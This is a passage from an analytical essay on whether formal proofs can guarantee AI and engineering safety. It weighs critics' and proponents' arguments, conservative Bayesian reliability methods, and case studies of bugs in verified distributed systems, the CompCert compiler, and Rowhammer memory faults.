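Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test their code, sees the main issue as whether people understand the world that well. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says of the guaranteed-safe design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince people that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

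Moving a problem can still be progress if the new problem is easier. The counting argument shows that the move gains nothing when the owner has only the trolley's own running record, so its value depends on how much people know about the trolley's surroundings.

Another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections seems not to apply to guaranteed-safe AI. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk that even a small AI model, with a few billion numerical parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but answers that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to check the model's outputs against a description of the world, without proving anything about the parameters. Steve Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, compares the checker to a gatekeeper. The AI system can compute a solution by any method, but it must submit a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper accepts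 the solution only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. The gatekeeper still relies on the world model for any specification about outcomes.

### Viruses and DNA machines

Dickson argues that relying on proof against a world model makes the problem harder for the most serious threats, because they involve biology or human behaviour, and nobody has a model of either that could support a proof. Dickson writes that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, someone would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of about two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

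Even a perfect simulator would need data on its starting state. A Google team spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that more capable AI would remove these obstacles soon enough. AI is getting better at proving theorems, but modelling and measurement come first, and experts have already spent millions of hours on them.

Ammann replies that this is the wrong kind of accuracy to require. A model that claims only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, for example, does not need a complete record of the starting conditions. Ammann suggests that a checker could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body. It would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and work out whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect a human,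 whatever happens in the rest of the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says that building a full defence around it is beyond current capabilities.

This is a good answer to the argument from simulation, since a safety claim usually needs much less detail than a forecast. But the list of surface proteins must then be complete, the calculations of how proteins bind must be right, and viruses must have no other way in. A includes all three conditions. Hatfield-Dodds stresses how much of biology is still unknown, including the function of a large share of human RNA. An attacker makes matters worse, because the probability ε treats model errors as accidents that happen at some rate, while someone designing a virus to pass the check would search for a route that the model leaves out.

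Hatfield-Dodds had taken a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro to mean that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which the talk compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says they meant something simpler. For example, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The world model for that proof has to describe the machine and how someone might tamper with it, but not the human body. The board would still have to judge whether each permitted sequence is harmless.

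A reader of Dickson's essay made the same complaint in general terms, objecting that Dickson had attacked the idea of proving arbitrary DNA safe when the actual proposals concerned narrower properties, such as a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens or a chip that works only in a permitted place. This seems fair for the DNA machine, but less fair to Dickson's critique as a whole, because Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote about wanting AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the molecules the research identifies may be. A list of approved molecules would be little help there, because the research is meant to find new ones.

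Another dispute concerns how strong the guarantees are supposed to be. Dickson wrote that proponents expect to prove failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñe objected that the approach only requires a bound on the probability of failure, which is true of the definition in the 2024 paper. Dickson answered that a bound is only of interest if it is close to zero. If a DNA machine could be made to produce a weapon on 1% of attempts, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting one. Dickson added that a guarantee at 50% confidence would probably need almost as much modelling as one near 100%. The inequality supports Dickson's first point, since a bound near zero requires assumptions that are almost certain. The point about modelling is only a guess, and Ammann's virus check suggests that some bounds could need much less work than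 a full simulation.

Omohundro disagrees with the sceptics. He thinks a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find the flaws. He has also appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, arguing that any safety property a system really has must have a proof. The theorem states that if a sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") is true in every situation that satisfies the axioms, then it has a proof from those axioms. But the trolley may be safe only because nobody ever spills oil in this warehouse. In that case, its safety has no proof until someone adds "there is never oil on the floor" to the axioms, and the theorem doesn't help anyone find out whether that is true.

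Ammann says that the method suits fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as the control of electrical grids and supply chains, and that it is not promising for making chatbots safe. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and the need for rigorous guarantees on powerful AI when asked why it matters, but concedes that these are often different advocates. This is probably the hardest criticism to answer, because the evidence that lets a proof avoid the limit is most plentiful for grids and machines, while much of the concern about advanced AI is about its effects on people. Ammann's answer is that securing grids, software and laboratories would itself make a hostile AI less dangerous, which is a reasonable aim but a smaller one than guaranteeing the AI system's behaviour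 in general.

Hatfield-Dodds also remarks that monitoring a system for anomalies would be pointless if its developers believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee applies only while A holds, and monitoring is useful in case A fails.

### When the argument is less certain than its conclusion

Even an argument based on solid science may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for catastrophes such as pandemics and asteroid impacts. They point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is giving its probability assuming the argument is sound. The underlying theory, the expert's model of the problem or the calculation may be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, they regard the estimate as suspect.

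Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might cause a catastrophe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) returns to the same problem and reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Nobody can be that sure of a long chain of reasoning, so even if Mangano's conclusion is right, the figure describes the calculation much better than it describes what anyone should believe about the risk.

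Formal methods reduce some of these doubts. A computer that checks every line of a proof removes nearly all mistakes in calculation, and Carroll's case for the known laws of physics addresses doubts about the theory. Neither does much to reduce mistakes in modelling the problem, such as leaving oil out of the description of a floor.

A doubt about the argument is also a different sort of probability from a rate of oil spills. Over a long period the owner can expect a certain number of spills, but an argument is either sound or flawed from the start. If the engineers made a mistake when they derived the braking clause, every trolley of that type has the same defect on its first day. The owner's 0.1% doubt is therefore the chance that the argument is flawed at all, and it cannot be spread evenly over the hours of operation.

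It doesn't follow that an owner who is 99.9% sure of the argument can claim nothing better than one in 1,000. The inequality at the start of this section is pessimistic, because it treats a false assumption as certain to cause a crash. The full equation includes P(failure if A is false), the risk that remains when the argument is wrong. Call this r, and suppose that a sound argument would mean one crash in a billion hours. The chance of a crash in the next hour is then about

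10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × r.

If r is one in 100, the total is about one in 100,000, and the one in a billion from the proof adds almost nothing to it. If r is one in a million, the total is two in a billion.

Under these assumptions, the owner can get close to a one-in-a-billion claim from a far more modest claim about how the trolley behaves if the proof is worthless. Showing a crash rate of one in a million hours takes about three million hours without a crash, which a fleet of 10,000 trolleys would log in less than two weeks. The same fleet would need 34 years to show one in a billion directly. The weak point is the owner's 99.9% confidence in the argument, which needs some justification. Checking the proof again will not provide it, because the doubt is about the proof's assumptions.

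## The case for combining proof with operating experience

Reliability engineers have long studied this situation, in which the owner has good reason to trust an argument but can't be certain of it. Much of their work comes from the Centre for Software Reliability in London, whose best-known researchers include Littlewood and Strigini. They agree with the critics that no proof can give certainty about a physical system, but they treat a proof as strong evidence. In their method, proof and analysis justify a high prior belief that a system is safe. A feasible amount of failure-free operation then strengthens that belief and limits how dangerous the system can plausibly be if the belief is wrong.

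### Belief that a system is perfect

Engineers usually state reliability as a failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start instead from the probability that a system has no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. They call this the probability of fault-freeness, and other authors call it the probability of perfection. "Perfection" here means only the absence of such faults, so a trolley that displays the wrong date is still perfect if no fault in it can make it hit the wall.

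A failure rate describes the trolley, while a probability of perfection describes what somebody knows about the trolley. The two also behave differently over time. A trolley that crashes once in a million hours has a 99.9% chance of getting through 1,000 hours, a 37% chance of getting through a million, and almost no chance of getting through ten million. A perfect trolley never crashes. An owner who is 90% sure that the trolley is perfect can therefore be at least 90% sure that it will not crash over any period, however long:

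P(no failure by time t) ≥ P(perfect), for every t.

Suppose a protection system will face 10,000 demands in its life, and its buyer wants to be 90% sure that it will handle them all. If the buyer relies on a failure rate, that rate must be about 10⁻⁵ per demand, and showing this at 95% confidence takes some 300,000 test demands without a failure. A 90% belief that the system is perfect gives at least the same assurance. Unlike a measured failure rate, this belief also carries over to a new site where some demands are more common, as long as the range of demands and the correct responses stay the same.

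Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) points out that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. (This implies that each aircraft flies about nine hours a day.) If we are 90% confident that the software has no faults that could cause such a failure, the chance is also at most 10%. American aviation guidance has a similar aim, that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Strigini and Povyakalo conclude that 90% confidence in the absence of such faults would by itself satisfy the requirement that Butler and Finelli showed testing could not establish.

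But the remaining 10% is much worse for the second fleet than for the first. If the first fleet, which meets the 10⁻⁹ target, is unlucky, it will probably have one failure in 30 years. If the second fleet has a fault, it might crash on 1% of flights. With a 10% chance of such a fault, the risk on the first flight is 10% of 1%, or one in 1,000. If the fault is present, about ten of 1,000 aircraft would crash on their first day. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore expect that regulators and the public would want evidence that even a faulty system would seldom fail.

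The comparison also assumes that people can accept a 10% chance of one failure. After a crash, an airline can ground the fleet while engineers look for the fault. If the failure is the release of an engineered virus, shutting the system down afterwards achieves much less, and a 10% risk over the system's life is far too high. Reducing the lifetime risk to one in a million this way would require 99.9999% confidence that the system is perfect.

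### What confidence supports before any testing

Most experts would rather say that a failure probability is probably small than that it is probably zero. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out how much such a statement supports. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most y. The most pessimistic reading is that the probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

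(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

Swapping x and y leaves the result unchanged, so a doubt of one in 1,000 raises it as much as a failure probability of one in 1,000. An expert who believes the failure probability is 10⁻⁴ has to be 99.91% sure of that figure to use 10⁻³ as a safe one. This is the same inequality as in the critics' case, with 1 − x replacing assumption coverage.

The formula came out of a dispute over the main protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software was originally required to achieve 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, which was also the lowest figure that a British nuclear guideline allowed anyone to claim for software. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim,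 and the regulators accepted the software on that basis. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at the time was roughly that reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ justified treating 10⁻³ as true. By their formula, this would have required 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. Statistical testing supported 10⁻³ directly, but only after the reactor had its licence.

On these numbers, a cap near 10⁻⁴ is sensible because that is about the lowest failure probability that testing can support. British regulators later paid more attention to confidence. Their safety principles, reissued in 2006, call for an independent team to check the finished software and for an independent assessment of the test programme. By contrast, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, sets bands of failure probability but gives no guidance on how sure an assessor should be that a system falls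 within its band, as Bishop and colleagues noted in 2011.

### Adding failure-free operation

The pessimistic reading becomes untenable as soon as the system passes a test, since a system that always fails would not have passed. Suppose an assessor believes with probability P that the system is perfect, and that otherwise it fails each demand with some unknown probability q. By Bayes' rule, after n demands without failure the chance that it fails the next one is

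(1 − P) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The assessor does not know q, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that gives the worst result, which is close to 1/n. If q were much larger, the system would almost certainly have failed during the test, and if it were much smaller, the system would hardly ever fail in future. Bishop and colleagues prove that spreading the doubt over many values of q cannot make the result any worse.

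If we are 90% confident beforehand that the system is perfect, and it then handles 10,000 demands without failure, the worst-case value of q is about one in 9,600, and the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.

| Evidence | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 90% belief in perfection, no testing | at most 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 clean demands, no prior knowledge | about 1 in 10,000 |
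| Both | at most about 1 in 250,000 |

The middle row uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge. It averages over that observer's beliefs, whereas the other two rows give worst cases.

A 90% belief improves on testing alone by a factor of about 25, however long the test. To bring the chance of a crash in the next hour down to one in a billion, a fleet of 10,000 trolleys running day and night needs about 39 million clean hours (five and a half months) with the 90% belief, compared with a billion (eleven years) without it. This makes the demonstration feasible, but the owner must run the trolleys around people to get the evidence, with up to a 10% chance of a crash while the hours accumulate.

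In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini were less hopeful about combining evidence. They wrote that a good development record followed by a long clean test would justify more confidence than the test alone, but not a "dramatic improvement". In one of their examples, an observer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours but is prepared to test it for only 1,000. The observer must more or less believe in that chance before the test starts. Their calculation gave no weight to the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero, and the later method gets much of its strength from that possibility.

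A strong prior belief in perfection is most useful for predictions further ahead. Without prior knowledge, a system that has run for a year without a failure has an even chance of getting through another. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, the chance is at least 83% for an assessor who began with a 50% belief in perfection, and at least 97% for one who began with 90%. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains confidence in critical systems in the same way. An assessor who is 95% sure that a system has no critical faults, and then sees n hours without a failure, can expect another 10n. The worst-case chance of getting through those 10n hours is about 96%. Over longer periods it falls back towards 95%, because n hours without a failure are weak evidence about a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000n hours.

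### Assumptions that only look cautious

An assumption that looks pessimistic before testing can produce an optimistic estimate afterwards. Suppose the assessor decides that if the system is faulty, every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Before the test, this means that a faulty system fails half the time on average. But a few clean demands rule out most of those values. After 10,000 of them, with the same 90% belief in perfection, the chance of failure on the next demand is about one in 900 million, some 3,500 times better than the worst case. The whole difference comes from an assumption for which nobody has any evidence, and whose caution Strigini and Povyakalo call deceptive.

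The worst case also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance of completing any number of future demands without failure, including after tests in which the system sometimes failed. They stress that an assumption can be conservative for one claim but not for another. An assessor therefore cannot multiply the 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the next demand by a million to cover the next million demands, but has to find the worst case again for the longer period. They also report that earlier work by Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao dropped the assumption that trials are independent and found that even small departures from it can change the results significantly.

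### Risk in early operation

Clean operation cannot help on the first day. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a new system whose makers are 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion missions. If they are wrong, they are still sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. The first mission then carries a risk of up to

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

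which is 10,000 times the figure in the safety case. As with the trolley owner's 0.1% doubt, almost all of the risk comes from the second term, so a tighter proven bound would hardly lower it.

In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) suggests working on the second term directly. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, and the other 10% on one flight in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. But the makers may also have evidence for a backup claim that the risk is at most one in 10,000 per flight even if the main argument fails. If they are sure of that claim, the passenger's risk falls to about one in 100,000. Regulators like to see such backup claims, though they would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, and Strigini thinks the regulators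 are right. After enough safe flights, the backup claim adds nothing because the flights have already ruled out a risk above one in 10,000.

After a single failure, the assessor can no longer believe that the system is perfect. Since the method assumes the worst about imperfect systems, the assessor must then conclude that the failure probability may be very high. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because it matches what engineers do. When a product that everyone thought immune to design faults fails, engineers take it out of service until they have found the cause or shown that a design fault did not cause the failure.

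### A pair of channels, one of them possibly perfect

A proof does not have to cover the whole system. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analysed a system with two channels, in which either channel alone can prevent the accident. Channel A is complex and does everything, so it will fail now and then. Channel B does only what safety requires and is simple enough that it may be perfect. For the trolley, A could be a learned controller and B an emergency brake with a proof. As Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, explain, the chance that the system fails on a demand is at most

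(probability that A fails on a demand) × (probability that B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair's chance of failing on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. Showing this by testing the pair as a whole would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

Multiplying failure rates was a mistake for the voting programs in Butler and Finelli's example, because a demand that makes one program fail is probably hard and so more likely to make the others fail. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by multiplying A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect, rather than by B's failure rate. A's failure may show that a demand is hard, but it has no bearing on whether B is imperfect, because B either had a fault or didn't when its builders finished it. The product is an upper bound on the probability that both fail because it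 treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does.

That reasoning holds when both numbers are known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and one mistake can make both estimates wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers used the same wrong figure for the floor's grip in both channels, and that this would make both fail together on one approach in ten. That alone adds one in 1,000 to the risk, which is 100 times the calculated bound. Two channels that share a world model are therefore much less useful than the formula suggests.

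Burns and Littlewood look for a case where the estimates are separate, and propose software that has to finish its calculations by a deadline. Engineers time channel A by running it, which can only underestimate the longest possible time. They time channel B by analysing its code against a model of the processor, which should overestimate the longest time. Burns and Littlewood argue that errors in measurement and errors in analysis have little to do with each other. The proof still depends on the processor model, which may contain a wrong figure from the processor's manual. The argument also depends on the deadlines being correct. If a deadline is too late to keep an aircraft stable, both channels can meet it and the aircraft will still be in danger.

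### What perfection would have to include

The world model includes both deadlines and the oil on the warehouse floor. If oil can ever get onto the floor and make the trolley crash, the trolley is not perfect, even if this happens only once in a million hours and the program has no mistakes. Belief in perfection therefore makes much more sense for permanent facts, such as the logic of a program, the design of a processor or the formula for stopping distance, than for conditions that can change, such as floors, weather and people.

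For these, an assessor has to go back to the other kind of belief, that the failure rate is probably below some small value y. Bishop and colleagues show that as the record of clean operation grows, the worst-case figure falls towards y but never below it. To support a one-in-a-billion claim, the owner must therefore have good reason to believe, before the trolleys start, that dangerous spills are at least that rare. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would be more comfortable judging that a simple design is completely right than that a complex one fails extremely rarely. If so, experts would be more comfortable making the judgement needed for the program than the one needed for its surroundings.

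The value of an operating record as evidence also depends on the software's surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that failure-free hours count fully only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a certain input switches it into a hidden maintenance mode. If that input never appears in the operating records but a new user's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail there despite its perfect history. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals in any way, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

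### Self-driving cars and recent extensions

Self-driving cars are a hard case for the method because few people would believe that a car in traffic cannot crash. Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to road testing, using prior belief to reduce the amount of testing needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites their work as showing that road tests sometimes still cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability people want.

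One response is to expand the fleet gradually as evidence accumulates. In a method called confidence bootstrapping, a company starts with a few vehicles, uses their failure-free record to calculate a worst-case chance of getting through the next stage without a failure, and expands only as far as that chance allows. If the company starts out 90% confident that the vehicles are perfect, for example, each failure-free period supports at least a 97% chance of getting through another with the same number of hours. This keeps risk low at the start, when the company knows least.

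Other extensions deal with the rule that testers should restart the count after every change to the software. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) combine claims of improvement with statistical evidence. They also look at labels such as "proven-in-use", which come up when companies seek approval for critical systems. Later work on autonomous vehicles assumes that a change improved the system, and uses safe operation before the change to support claims about the system after it. This can save a great deal of driving, but the assumption needs its own support, for the reason Littlewood gave about the last repair.

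The 2026 paper examines the records themselves. Its example is a monitor that watches a car's planned path and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should, and a log that records only "error" does not show which happened. Salako and Muhammad find that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

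Their account of how engineers would label the errors matters more for the argument over world models. Engineers can see what happens when the monitor lets the car continue, but when it brakes, they can't see what would have happened otherwise. A safe stop doesn't show that braking was necessary. They have to simulate the missing outcome using a model of the car and the other drivers, so even counting the failures of a system that intervenes in the world can require a world model.

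### Where the prior belief comes from

The main objection to the middle position, which Strigini and Povyakalo raise themselves, is that nobody knows how to check the 90% figure. People become good at judging probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and seldom learns the true failure rate of the most reliable ones.

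A record of similar products could help. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded n times out of n. For this observer, the probability that it succeeds the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). In the table, "success" means a perfect product. The table shows how many earlier successes each level of belief requires, and what that belief supports after 10,000 demands without a failure.

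| Prior belief in perfection | Earlier products needed, all perfect | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% | 98 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.9% | 998 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The figures in the middle column are optimistic. They depend on the earlier products resembling the new one, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Nobody can be certain that a product with a long clean record is perfect either, so Strigini and Povyakalo would replace the zero failure rate with a very small one, which means the assurance no longer lasts forever. The first AI system with a machine-written model of its surroundings would have no close predecessors, and the 50% in the first row reflects ignorance rather than evidence.

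The engineers' best reply is that their method needs much less certainty from the prior than a proof alone, which allows only a one-in-a-billion doubt. Even a 90% belief is useful. If the expert says 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the result after 10,000 demands without a failure is about seven times too low. That error is serious, but it is much smaller than the factor of 10,000 between a claim and the early risk in the 2024 example.

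Researchers can also check whether experts who say they are 90% sure are right nine times in ten, which nobody could do for odds of a billion to one. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory that confidence in fault-freeness, based on following standards, can support conservative predictions of failure-free operation. Bishop and colleagues (2024) also want companies and regulators to study historical evidence of how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly, because those two numbers determine the risk of a new system.

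## How often the assumptions behind proofs have failed

Researchers have already compiled part of that history by searching verified programs for bugs, testing the memory chips that every program relies on, and comparing published measurements with later ones. Their results are evidence of how large P(A is false) is in practice, the first point on which the proponents, the critics and the reliability engineers disagree.

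### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that it can carry on when one fails. The computers stay in agreement by following a set of rules called a protocol, which is hard to program correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved the protocol code correct with machine-checked proofs. Each system has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers read the code and specifications, and checked whether bugs known from unverified systems also occurred in these three. They also ran the systems on a network and a file system that misbehaved in ways real ones are allowed to, for example by delivering a message twice.

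They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, although they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Eleven bugs involved the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

The shim-layer bugs most resemble the trolley's oily floor, because each proof depends on a description of how the shim and everything beyond it will behave. Chapar's algorithms require a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could keep users of one server from ever seeing an update. Verdi's developers assumed that the operating system would deliver a client's whole request at once. When it delivered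 only part, the server crashed.

Another of Verdi's crashes came from code that a tool had generated from the proved program itself. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a function on the leading server had to list the missed requests. The function called itself once for each request and eventually ran out of the memory set aside for such calls. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory limits. The server that was catching up could then crash the others one after another.

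Whether one of the specification bugs counts as a bug depends partly on what "correctness" means. IronFleet ignores duplicate copies of a request so that it doesn't carry out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification left this feature out, and that correctness as they understood it did not require it. The tool bugs were less debatable, since two of the three could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs as verified.

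The locations of the bugs are weak evidence of where faults occur, because the study excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, and so was unlikely to find many faults there. The comparison with unverified systems also has a weakness, which Jones (2017) raised in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Because proof takes a great deal of work, Jones thinks the fair comparison is with systems that other developers have checked by other techniques with the same resources.

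### A verified compiler

A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor, so if it makes a mistake, what was proved about the original code may not hold for the program that runs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and suspected a bug in any compiler whose version gave a different result from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including compilers routinely used for safety-critical equipment.

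One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation is correct. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. They traced two more problems to CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions with numbers too large to fit. Its developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject these instructions, and it did.

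The main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the unverified part. After about six years of processor time in total on testing, Yang's team had found no wrong translations in the version then under development. In the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges the program to run faster, the team found bugs in every other compiler it tested but none in CompCert.

Six years is about 190 million seconds. Even if each test had taken only a second and every test had been run on the final version, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of at most one wrong translation in about 63 million random programs. The tool also didn't generate floating-point numbers, text strings or functions that call themselves, all of which are common in real programs.

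Yang's results also partly answer Jones's question. On a million random programs, the rate of wrong translations by LLVM, an unverified compiler, fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to about two in a million in version 2.8, as its developers fixed bugs that included some of Yang's. Testing and repair can evidently reduce errors greatly without proof. But the version 2.8 figure makes LLVM look more reliable than it is, because it comes from the same kind of test that the developers had been using to find the bugs.

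The method also relied on the assumption that unrelated compilers seldom make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program gave good reason to doubt this. Yet Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, and they suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in quite different ways. It would have been hard to predict that independence would fail in the first case and apparently hold in the second.

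### Memory that changes when its neighbours are read

Proofs about software normally assume that the hardware works correctly. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that reaches down to its C code. Its developers publish a list of everything the proof assumes, *What the Proofs Assume*, which includes the correctness of the hardware and of about 340 lines of assembly code. They see a short, complete list as a strength, because anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines.

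The assembly code is certainly a small piece, but "the hardware works correctly" is a large assumption, and a widespread exception to it came to light in 2014. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) studied DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores data in rows of cells. It showed that a program that repeatedly reads one row can change the data in the rows next to it, an effect now called Rowhammer. *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, a draft by Berger and Naseredini, explains that the usual mathematical definitions of programming languages assume that reading or writing one memory location leaves all the others unchanged, so a proof built on such a definition relies on the same assumption.

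*RowHammer* (2016), a later summary of the research, reports that the fault was present in 110 of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014, including all those from 2012 and 2013. The oldest affected module dated from 2010. The researchers concluded that the problem had arrived with more advanced manufacturing, as memory cells became smaller and closer together.

These figures count modules in which a tester could produce the error, so they are not failure rates. An affected module might run for years without meeting the pattern of reads that triggers it. This is also why the enormous operating record of computers gave so little protection. People would soon have noticed errors that occurred in ordinary use, but an attacker can produce the pattern on purpose. The record of older chips was also evidence only about those chips. The assumption had probably been true enough of memory made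 in 2008, but it became false a few years later without any change in the software or its proofs.

In *A realistic view of formal verification*, Mahony (2022) replied to an engineer who called the link between formal models and the real world a weak point. Mahony answered that the same could be said of all science and engineering, and suggested that differences between a proved design and the manufactured object are a subtler threat.

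Some verifiers are trying to replace the blanket assumption with a detailed model of the hardware. In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Gruetter and Roscoe (2025) wrote machine-readable descriptions of eight chips from their reference manuals and used them to prove that the chips have or lack certain security properties. They report that such manuals are written in English prose that is often incomplete and prone to inaccuracies. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) describes work on proving that secrets cannot leak through the time that operations take. The proof relies entirely on a new contract that states what the hardware must do, so somebody then has to establish that real chips meet it.

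### Published uncertainties

A world model for a warehouse machine also needs measured numbers, such as the grip of the floor. Scientists usually publish a measurement with an uncertainty, so it is possible to check later how often the uncertainty was wide enough.

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that the published uncertainties for the fundamental constants of physics were consistently too small. It measured this with a surprise index, the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old value. The index would be 2% if errors followed a normal distribution, but it ranged from about 10% to 40%, according to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999).

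Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than five and more than ten times that uncertainty.

| Field | More than 5 times | More than 10 times |
|---|---|---|
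| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 4.2% |
| Fundamental constants | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medical research | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 6 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The last column is as far out on the normal curve as the trolley owner's calculation from 100 stops, where the curve gave a chance below 10⁻²³. Disagreement between laboratories differs from variation between stops, so the 3% doesn't mean that the brakes fail 3% of the time. But where people have been able to check the normal curve that far out, the probability it gave was too low by about 20 powers of ten.

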